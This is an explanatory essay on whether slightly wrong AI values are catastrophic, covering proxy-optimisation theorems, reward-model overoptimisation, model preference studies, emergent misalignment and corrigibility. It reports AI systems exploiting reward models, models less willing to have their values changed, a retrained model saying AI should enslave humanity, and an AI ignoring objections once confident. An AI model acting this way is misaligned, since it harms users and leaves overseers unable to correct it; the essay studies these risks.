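Answering this requires definitions of "optimise" and "ruinous". An optimiser takes probabilities $p$ for the possible states of the world and turns them into new ones, which Cross and colleagues write as $\Omega_k(g,p)$, where $g$ is the function being optimised and $k$ is the optimising power. With no power, the probabilities stay the same. More power never lowers the expected value of $g$. As $k$ grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where $g$ is close to its maximum, and the expected value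 of $g$ approaches that maximum. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

A value function $g$ is $\eta$-catastrophic for $f$ if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected human value ends at $\eta$ or below:

$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta$$

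A value function is catastrophic without qualification if $\eta$ is the lowest value that $f$ takes anywhere. This definition is strict because it excludes value functions that lead to disaster under most but not all optimisers.

In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states and people rate each one from 0 to 1. The guarantee is that the AI's rating differs from the human one in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. Cross and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. The AI agrees with people about everything except the crash:

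| What the trains do | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four states are equally likely at first, a Boltzmann optimiser with power 1 raises the probability of a crash only from 25% to 31%. The probability rises to 70% with power 10 and to above 99.99% with power 100. A weak AI with these values would therefore look slightly erratic, while a powerful one would almost always crash the trains.

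Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. If people don't rate all states alike, and don't rate any state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic value function can pass the test if and only if

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. In other words, a single error is enough, because the AI can rate the worst state as 1 and everything else correctly. Only a test that allows no errors at all excludes it. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and the researchers would have to be right about every one.

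Theorem 4.2 covers people who do consider some states perfect. If there are $m$ of these, and $f$ takes at least three different values, the threshold becomes

$$\beta \ge \frac{m+1}{|X|}$$

For a catastrophe, the AI now has to misjudge every perfect state as well as the worst one, since otherwise an optimiser might settle on a perfect state. If people gave 1.0 to both trains going straight, the AI would have to be wrong about two of the four states. But with only one error, the AI could rate the crash as 1.0 too, and a Boltzmann optimiser that started from equal probabilities would then crash the trains about half the time. This isn't a catastrophe under the theorem's definition, because some other optimiser would always have chosen the safe setting.

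### A thin spike

One might hope for better results in a world that varies smoothly. Cross and colleagues next describe each state by $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. Both value functions have to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. The guarantee is that if researchers sample states from a probability density, the AI's rating is rarely far from the human one:

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

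According to Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic $g$ exists for every such $f$, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

The proof constructs an example. Suppose a state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, its human value is also $x$, and the AI's rating may be off by more than 0.05 in fewer than 1% of states. The AI's ratings match the human values, except that the extremes are trimmed slightly so that no rating is below 0.025 or above 0.975, and two narrow regions are then changed. The first is a spike that rises to 1 at $x = 0$, the worst state, and ends at $x = 0.003$. The second is a dip to 0, for instance within 0.003 on either side of $x = 0.5$, which is needed because the function has to reach 0 as well. The ratings are badly wrong in at most 0.9% of states, which is within the limit, and their correlation with the human values over the whole range is about 0.99. But the AI's highest-rated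 state is the worst possible one, and enough optimisation will take it there.

This is an almost pure case of extremal Goodhart. The AI agrees with people about nearly every state it is likely to encounter by chance. But as its optimising power grows, it spends less of its time in those ordinary states, so the agreement becomes irrelevant.

Cross and colleagues concede that the spike isn't a natural shape for a value function. But when a state has many dimensions, a "thin" spike can fill almost none of the space and still be wide in every dimension. If a state consists of 100 numbers, a region that covers half the range of each makes up only $2^{-100}$ of the space, or about one part in $10^{30}$. The AI's ratings could be wrong across that whole region without any sudden jump, and researchers who tested states at random would almost certainly miss the error. A better reason for optimism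 is that training may have no particular tendency to produce errors where they would do the most harm.

### The right attributes in the wrong proportions

The third version uses attributes again and addresses Neth's complaint about subset proxies. The AI now cares about everything that people care about, and both always prefer more of any attribute, but the AI may weigh the attributes differently. If people value $2a + b$ and the AI values $a + 2b$, it will tend to produce too much of $b$.

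Theorem 6.1 concerns the Pareto frontier, which consists of the states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. If the feasible attribute states form a bounded set, an $\eta$-catastrophic AI of this type exists if and only if some state $s^*$ on the frontier has

$$U(s^*) \le \eta$$

So the worst that can happen is the worst point on the frontier, since every frontier point is the AI's favourite under some weighting of the attributes. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some trade-offs between the two, its ideal is to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

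The damage now depends on how bad the worst point on the frontier is. With 99 units and the square roots, that point gives everything to one good and is worth 58% of the best. No AI that values all three goods will settle on anything worse, whatever weights it gives them. An AI of this type can reach the lowest feasible value only if the feasible region contains a state that is better in some respect and worse in another than each other state. Cross and colleagues think such regions are possible but not very natural.

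The cube root is less forgiving. (It doesn't quite fit the theorem, because extra freedom adds nothing when there is no novelty, but the arithmetic is easy to do directly.) Suppose the AI divides its resources in proportion to the weights it gives the goods, and that its only mistake is to give novelty too little weight:

| Weight on novelty, compared with the correct one | Units for novelty | Value kept, cube root | Value kept, square roots |
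|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 19.8 | 95% | 99% |
| A tenth | 4.7 | 66% | 92% |
| A hundredth | 0.49 | 32% | 86% |
| A thousandth | 0.05 | 15% | 83% |
| None | 0 | 0% | 82% |

Even under the harsher formula, the AI has to underweight novelty by a factor of about a hundred to lose two thirds of the value, and that is not a small error.

### When a small error stays small

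There is also a simple result in the opposite direction. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, without exception. Let $x_f$ be the best state by human standards and $x_g$ the best by the AI's. Then

$$f(x_g) \;\ge\; g(x_g) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; g(x_f) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; f(x_f) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the assumption that the two functions are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart. The middle step holds because $x_g$ is the AI's favourite. People therefore lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however powerful the AI is. The factor of 2 is necessary. At the railway junction, an AI with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ might rate both trains going straight at 0.8 instead of 0.9, and a turn by train 2 at 0.8 instead of 0.7. It would then be indifferent between the two outcomes and might choose the turn, in which case people would lose 0.2.

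This is compatible with the thin spike because the two results allow errors in different places. The spike can occur when an AI is nearly right in *almost all* states, while the $2\varepsilon$ bound requires it to be nearly right in *all* of them. The four researchers doubt that anyone could feasibly enforce this requirement, because the largest gap between two functions can change drastically when either function changes in one tiny region. Testing a sample of states can show that large errors are rare, but it can't rule them out.

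The derivation uses the bound at only two states, the human favourite and the AI's favourite, so the AI can be wrong about every other state without affecting the result. This suggests an easier approach, in which people could concentrate on finding out what the AI would choose and judging that outcome. But they would have to identify the outcome before the AI brought it about and judge it correctly, and judging it may be hard if it is unlike anything they have seen.

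Small losses are also compatible with another discouraging result. Cross and colleagues report that Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking for agents that act step by step, and found that essentially no pair of reward functions is "unhackable". A pair is unhackable if an agent can never raise its score on one while lowering its score on the other. Even a trivial loss violates this definition, so two reward functions can be hackable and still satisfy the $2\varepsilon$ bound. The result therefore implies that some conflict is nearly always possible, but not that it is serious.

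### How likely are the bad cases?

The theorems by Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic value functions exist among those that pass the test. They don't show that training is likely to produce one, which is a much stronger claim. Cross and colleagues expect that if the test is strong, the most natural value functions that pass it will be well aligned.

To estimate the probability of catastrophe, we need a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. One obvious choice is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that a short computer program can specify. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. But a program's length depends on the language, or more exactly on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs it. A love of train crashes might take a thousand extra lines to specify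 in one language and a single symbol in another designed for the purpose. By choosing the machine, we can make the probability of a given value function as large or as small as we like. So even if training favours simple values, that doesn't settle how likely catastrophe is until we know which values count as simple in a real training process.

In *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, a flipped minus sign is again ruinous, but small changes usually have small effects. If human value is $-(x-3)^2$, which is highest at $x = 3$, and an AI's values are the same except that they peak at 3.1, the AI's favourite outcome is only 0.01 below the best possible human value. The note conjectures that, of the approximate values an AI would really end up with, a non-trivial fraction would be catastrophic and a non-trivial fraction would turn out well. That seems a sensible guess,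 but it rules out only probabilities of catastrophe close to 0 or 1.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for the much stronger claim that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed goal that concerns only outcomes is catastrophic once the agent is capable enough. They measure catastrophe against two baselines. One is the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, like that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the value achieved by a highly capable agent with a random goal, which might rearrange the whole world in pursuit of it. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two. The danger in their model comes from the agent's competence, since simple or random behaviour is safe.

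Marklund and colleagues argue that giving an agent a safe goal would require an impractically large number of bits of information about human preferences. If $r^*$ is the true reward function and $\hat r$ is the agent's version of it, the designers have to supply a message of at least $I(r^*; \hat r)$ bits, where $I$ is the mutual information between the two. The number needed must depend on how varied human preferences could have been to begin with, so this argument has a version of the same problem as the simplicity prior. If human values have a lot of structure that a learning system can learn easily, fewer bits may be enough. The result is a good reason to distrust a goal that developers fix once and an AI then pursues without limit, but it is weaker evidence about how far off a trained AI's values would be.

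There is more agreement that limiting optimisation pressure helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that the right limit on capabilities both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which pick from among the better options instead of always taking the best. The railway AI is a small illustration, since its values were just as wrong at power 1 as at power 100 and the difference in outcome came from its power.

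### Survival as one attribute among many

In these models, survival is a value like any other. If the proxy leaves it out, an AI that optimises as far as it can will reduce it to its lower bound, which for a population is zero people. In the near miss at the centre of the debate, the proxy includes only survival, so people survive while everything else they value falls to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the AI always prefers more of whatever its proxy includes. If the proxy measures survival by the number of people, the AI will keep adding people, each with the least possible freedom and novelty. An AI that was satisfied with a population of some fixed size would stop adding people once it reached that size, and might have resources to spare.

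Treating survival as just another quantity to trade off is probably wrong. The cube root gives a value of zero to both a population without novelty and no population at all, but most people would not consider those equally bad. Freedom and novelty also need someone to enjoy them. Suppose instead that keeping people alive takes 33 units, that nothing has value if they die, and that if they live, the value is the square root of freedom plus the square root of novelty. The best division is then worth about 11.5. An AI that ignores novelty achieves about 8.1, or 71% of the best value, while one that ignores survival achieves zero.

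In this version, the dependence also runs in only one direction. An AI that wants people to be free has to keep them alive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, but wanting them alive gives it no such reason to make them free. None of the theorems show which attributes an AI would tend to miss together. If whatever made it miss novelty usually made it miss survival too, there would be few worlds in which people survived but lacked novelty.

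## What do trained models show about how closely AIs learn human values?

Researchers can use mathematics to work out which errors would be disastrous, but they have to study trained models to learn which errors training tends to produce. Most of that evidence comes from language models, programs that developers train first to predict vast amounts of human text and then to act as helpful assistants.

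A trained model might represent human values accurately enough to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. It might also act on those values in familiar cases, such as helping someone write a letter to a landlord. But it might not act on them if it had far more power than it had in training. A competent swindler understands honesty, and plenty of people who are honest with small sums have never had the chance to steal a large one. The dispute about narrow targets is mainly about what an AI would do with great power, while almost all the evidence is about what models represent and how they behave in ordinary use.

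### Do models know what people value?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had weakened one of the older reasons for pessimism about alignment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, had often described "value identification", the problem of how to produce a function that an advanced AI could use to identify valuable outcomes. Yudkowsky's example was a genie who, when someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, throws her out instead of carrying her to safety.

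GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, seldom made that kind of mistake. It generally did what people meant, even when their literal words implied something else, and it gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that it was on the way to solving value identification about as well as an ordinary human could. He also thought it important that developers could use this ability directly, by asking a future model whether an outcome was good and treating the answer as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising human value. In his view, human values are too complex to write down in full, so an AI has to learn them, but this complexity is little evidence of how hard it is to align AIs that do learn.

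Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was always getting human values into what the AI wants, and that their complexity makes this harder because there is more to get right. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the essay with the genie, saying that it was about what an AI must value, not what it can predict. He compared an AI's skill at predicting human judgements to very smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though a lack of them was never what stopped anyone from building one.

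Barnett had already granted that knowing human values differs from caring about them, so the remaining disagreement is narrower. It is about whether an explicit judge of outcomes makes the caring easier to instil. One commenter guessed Barnett's reasoning was that a developer can now point to human values with a very short message, such as a line of code that asks a language model what is good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. Another commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is a short message too. That comparison seems unfair, because a language model built into the AI could keep up with it and have the same information, while a stranger on the phone would be slower and know nothing about the decision.

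A better objection in the same discussion concerns simplicity. As a model learns more about the world, it takes less extra information to point to human values within what it knows, but it also takes less to point to any other goal. What matters is whether the right goal is simpler than the wrong ones that would do equally well in training, and a better understanding of the world doesn't necessarily change that order. (The discussion also includes a concession from the MIRI side, that its researchers had not expected models to handle language this well before they could match humans in general science.)

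Barnett's evidence is mainly about what models know and, to a lesser extent, how they behave in familiar cases. It does count against one argument for a narrow target, that developers would have to specify a thousand separate values by hand and would forget a crucial one. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, went further and said that current models already care about people's preferences. He thought the real issue was whether powerful AIs would care robustly, including under much greater optimisation pressure. Researchers can test a small version of this by optimising a system's outputs to score well on a learned model of human preferences.

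### Optimising for a learned judge

When developers train assistants, they use a model called a reward model as a proxy for people. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long this proxy remains useful. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a large reward model, the "gold model", which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised for the proxies' scores and measured how the gold scores changed.

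They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the language model itself so that its answers score better. For both methods they measured how far the results had moved from the original model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that these curves fitted the gold scores:

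$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls while optimisation is still raising the proxy's score. With best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If the curves continued far enough, all the gains would be gone at twice the distance of the peak with best-of-$n$, and at about 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning.

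The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than it sounds, because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, from about 2.4 to about 3.2 in this case.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and so did training them on more comparisons, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The more capable model therefore didn't exploit the proxy's faults any sooner, which is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

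Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then half of any improvement in the proxy score is expected to be real, so the expected gold score keeps rising. For it to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern. For example, the proxy may be especially wrong about the unusual answers it scores highest.

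Later work suggests that the effect also occurs in other set-ups. Some newer training methods learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted them well too.

The largest successor is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and asked how far a given amount of preference data allows optimisation to go. In their theoretical model, the improvement $\Delta$ in true reward can never exceed

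$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much possible answers vary in quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The second limit has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so the most anyone can do is to find the best of the relevant answers among those $2M$. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. To double the improvement once data are the limit, one would have to go from about a thousand relevant answers to about a trillion.

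In the model, the quality of each answer is independent of every other. Real preferences have more structure, so someone who has learned that people dislike insults can apply this to a sentence nobody has rated. But the experiments used real reward models, which can generalise in this way, and the same slow growth still fitted the results very closely. Aouad and colleagues infer that developers should increase the permitted divergence only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. If developers optimise harder than that, they risk producing answers that score well on the proxy but that people don't like.

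These results only partly support the idea that value is fragile. A learned judge of preferences becomes unreliable under optimisation pressure that is tiny compared with what a superintelligence could apply. But the early optimisation produced real improvements, and the decline that followed was smooth. This looks much more like slightly wrong weights than like a thin spike in the judge's scores at the worst possible outcome, though a spike that occupied one part in $10^{30}$ of the possibilities would never have turned up among 60,000 answers. The gold standard was itself only a model in most of these experiments, and the language models could only write.

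### What models choose when they have to choose

Reward models are judges that developers build on purpose. A finished assistant may also have acquired preferences that nobody intended. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, since a model may simply favour whichever option comes first, and then fitted a bell curve to the utility of each outcome, with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ for outcome $x$. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divided the gap between the means by the combined spread:

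$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, so it is 50% when the means are equal. If this formula predicts a model's choices well, the choices are coherent.

In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$) in fewer than 1% of the sampled cases. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

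The most notorious results concern the value of lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve for the utility of saving $N$ people there:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Comparing two such curves shows how many lives in one country the model values as much as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is encouraging, but they were also less willing to have their values changed.

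If models really have such preferences, they have learned human values with some ugly distortions that their developers didn't intend. Several groups have since questioned whether the method reveals preferences at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

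This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was impartial. Mazeika and colleagues had already said that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and a person who claims to be neutral may still show a bias when forced to choose. But the bias disappears when the model is allowed to say that lives are equal, and that matters a good deal because an AI running a health service would rarely have to pick a nationality.

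The exchange rates also depend on the task the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, placing the same questions inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them, including how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. This is probably partly because, when two utility curves have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$, so a modest change in utility becomes a large change in the rate. The ten-to-one ratio is therefore much less trustworthy than the finding that a model's preferences have some stable order.

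A model might have a stable ranking of outcomes and still not pursue the ones it ranks high in other circumstances. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for something like this. They measured the preferences of seven models and found them coherent, as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

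Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause, so the content of an outcome can affect a model's behaviour. But that effect came from a kind of harm that developers commonly train models to avoid, not from the models' own ranking.

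Models seem to have learned a fairly stable sense of which outcomes people consider better, with biases that show up under some kinds of questioning. Zhou and Ackerman's results make it doubtful that models pursue those outcomes unasked. This weakens the alarming reading of *Utility Engineering*, but also a comforting one. If a model's high ranking of human lives doesn't motivate it to protect them, the ranking is poor evidence that a more powerful and purposeful successor would protect people.

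### When one bad lesson spreads

Yudkowsky's thought experiments remove one value and keep the rest. Katja Grace's comparison with faces suggests that training would get every feature slightly wrong instead. An experiment by Betley and colleagues, first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, points to a third possibility.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers to requests for philosophical reflections included the claim that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity, and its answers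 to other questions sometimes included harmful or violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports in a summary of the work that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting, where the model learns to write the same sort of code for someone with a good reason to want it. A natural interpretation is that the model picks up what the examples imply about the character of whoever wrote them and applies this elsewhere. Another is that the new training wears away earlier safety training. Nature Asia (2026) says in its English summary that how the behaviour spreads is still unclear.

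The researchers selected the questions, so the 20 percent figure doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. The effect also varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll described the misalignment as surprisingly broad "in some cases", and the numbers don't support a much stronger claim.

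After learning to write sabotaged code, the model also became contemptuous of people, though nobody had trained it to be. Training apparently can't remove one of a model's values and leave the others unchanged. This makes it look less likely that an AI would have every human value except boredom, and more likely that it would go wrong in many respects at once. Good lessons might also spread, so that developers needn't teach each value separately, but whether values that shift together would also survive together in an AI with great power is a further question. The experiment goes a step beyond familiar cases by testing the model in conversations unlike its latest training, but it is still far from a test of a model that controls anything.

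### Researchers disagree about the same evidence

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

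One of their reasons resembles Barnett's. Garriga-Alonso says that training on human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, believes that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from it. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude relies on that understanding. It sets out principles in ordinary language, so it can guide Claude only if Claude already understands words such as "helpful" and "harmless".

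Their other reason is that developers have been able to make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso thinks this will continue, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, AI development is more like aircraft design than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The argument depends on people being able to see the errors and survive them while they learn from them.

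Researchers who have worked on alignment inside the companies are more cautious about what the good behaviour means. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, agreed that developers could improve their safeguards step by step, but he told Transformer that they were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models at that time weren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found early methods of using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones better than he expected, but he thought many things would start to break once models were far beyond human ability.

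These views are closer than they appear in headlines. Dalrymple's lower figure is still at least a 5% chance of extinction, and Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and a large investment in safety. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. Almost everyone in the article accepts that current models understand people well and usually behave acceptably. They disagree about how much of this would carry over to a system whose work people can no longer check.

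### From ordinary use to strong optimisation

Good behaviour is evidence against any account of an AI's values that predicts bad behaviour in the same situations. It has made it hard to maintain that a trained AI will take requests as literally as Yudkowsky's genie. But it can't help us choose between two accounts whose predictions differ only once the AI is much more powerful, and that is the choice we want to make. For a related reason, Amodei expects trouble around the point where AIs overtake people, because they will then be able to do far more things, including hiding what they are doing.

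Even without deception, a rare error becomes common when a system selects for it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful but gets the highest possible score because it exploits a fault in the reward model. Someone who reads a hundred ordinary answers has a 99% chance of seeing none of these. Now suppose a system uses the same two models to write and score several answers, and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a harmful answer 0.1% of the time when it chooses from 10 answers, about 10% of the time when it chooses from 1,000, and 99.8% of the time when it chooses from 60,000.

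It makes sense to test models under increasing optimisation pressure as well as in ordinary use, as Gao and colleagues did. They successfully predicted results for 60,000 answers from results for 1,000, which suggests that people can sometimes use weak optimisation to predict the effects of somewhat stronger optimisation. If this also held for more capable AIs, developers could estimate where the peak lies and stop optimising before they reach it.

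This is hard to rely on for two reasons. First, Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall because they had a gold model to score every answer. When an AI proposes a new economic system or a redesigned human body, nobody has a gold model, and people might see only the proxy's score, which would still be going up. Second, the curve for best-of-$n$ did not describe reinforcement learning, even with the same kind of reward models and the same measure of distance. A superintelligence would optimise by yet another method, for which no one has measured a curve.

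## Can an AI be safe without having exactly the right values?

Nobody can measure in advance what a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would do. Several proposals therefore try to make its exact values matter less, either by having the AI learn what people want or by limiting the harm its mistakes can do.

### Asking for what people mean

Indirect specification means giving an AI the goal of finding out what people want and doing it, instead of listing human values for it. Similarly, someone who hires a decorator who knows them well can ask for the house to be done as they would like it, without listing every colour and fitting. In the modest form, the AI does what people mean by their requests. In Yudkowsky's more ambitious form, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be.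 It then acts on the wishes that would agree.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this avoids one large difficulty. They think it would be hopeless to identify every human desire and fix its weight for all time, but also unnecessary. They argue that loading all of people's preferences into an AI can't be harder than giving it a single goal that points at people and whatever they are trying to do, and that humanity might one day manage that. This concession is significant because the number of human values was one of the oldest reasons for thinking the target tiny.

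Yudkowsky and Soares still think this is hard, because the goal has to pick out the right "people" and the right sense of "what they are trying to do". An AI that counted all living things as people might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Another might let humanity grow and change, but steer the changes towards its own odd preferences. Developers would also have to instil the goal using present training methods, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider far too coarse, and probably while racing their competitors. Even if developers succeeded, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly wouldn't expect the goal to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

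The nematode example is not very convincing as a misunderstanding, since current language models know what their developers mean by "people". But an AI would use that knowledge to correct a bad reading of its goal only if it already cared what the developers meant, and the goal was supposed to make it care.

An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen to them, but the reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. Suppose people object to 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If an AI is 60% confident that its plan is good and people object, its confidence should fall to 14%, so it stops. If it started out 99.9% confident, the same objection leaves it 99.1% confident, and it carries on. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, warns against relying on uncertainty for this reason. The AI may stop deferring once it has learned enough, which is known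 as the problem of fully updated deference. It may also want to learn in ways people would hate, such as scanning their brains.

An AI that was confident it was right would do little harm by ignoring objections if it was, but if it was slightly wrong, it would have no reason to check whether it was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that making an AI willing to let people modify it when they discover a mistake matters much more in practice than getting it to do what people mean.

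### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that it makes the target much larger. He imagines an AI that acts on people's short-term preferences about what it should do, instead of on a long-term plan for the world. One of those preferences is to stay able to correct the AI. If the AI roughly respects this, it will tell people about its flaws and help repair them, and each repair should make it better at finding the next flaw. Developers could then start anywhere in a broad region, which Christiano calls a basin of attraction, and the remaining errors would shrink, so they wouldn't have to hit a precise target and stay on it.

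A toy model makes the idea more definite. Let $e$ be the AI's error, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In each round, growing capability adds some new error $d$. The AI and its developers also remove some error, and they remove most when there is something to fix and the AI is still good enough to help:

$$e_{\text{next}} = e + d - r\,e(1-e)$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.08$, the basin is broad. An AI that starts with any error below 0.8 ends up close to 0.2, while one that starts above 0.8 gets steadily worse. The error falls to zero only if the AI's capabilities stop growing. If $d$ rises to 0.12, the edge of the basin moves in to 0.6 and the error settles at 0.4. If $d$ exceeds 0.125, the basin disappears, and even an AI that started out perfect gets steadily worse. I made the numbers up, so they aren't evidence of where real AIs are, but they do show that slightly faster development can eliminate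 a broad basin.

Critics doubt that an AI would stay corrigible as it becomes more capable. To keep itself corrigible, the AI has to understand corrigibility, want it, and foresee how learning and reflection will affect it, while those same processes are changing the AI. Corrigibility may also be easier to lose than to regain, because a corrigible AI lets people change its values, including in ways that accidentally make it less corrigible, whereas an incorrigible AI resists being changed back. Defenders answer that any AI's goals might drift, so the problem isn't specific to corrigibility. That seems to me only a partial answer, because the basin was supposed to protect against drift. A more promising reply is that, if the changes come slowly enough, people can test the AI after each one and use a corrigible AI to help build the next.

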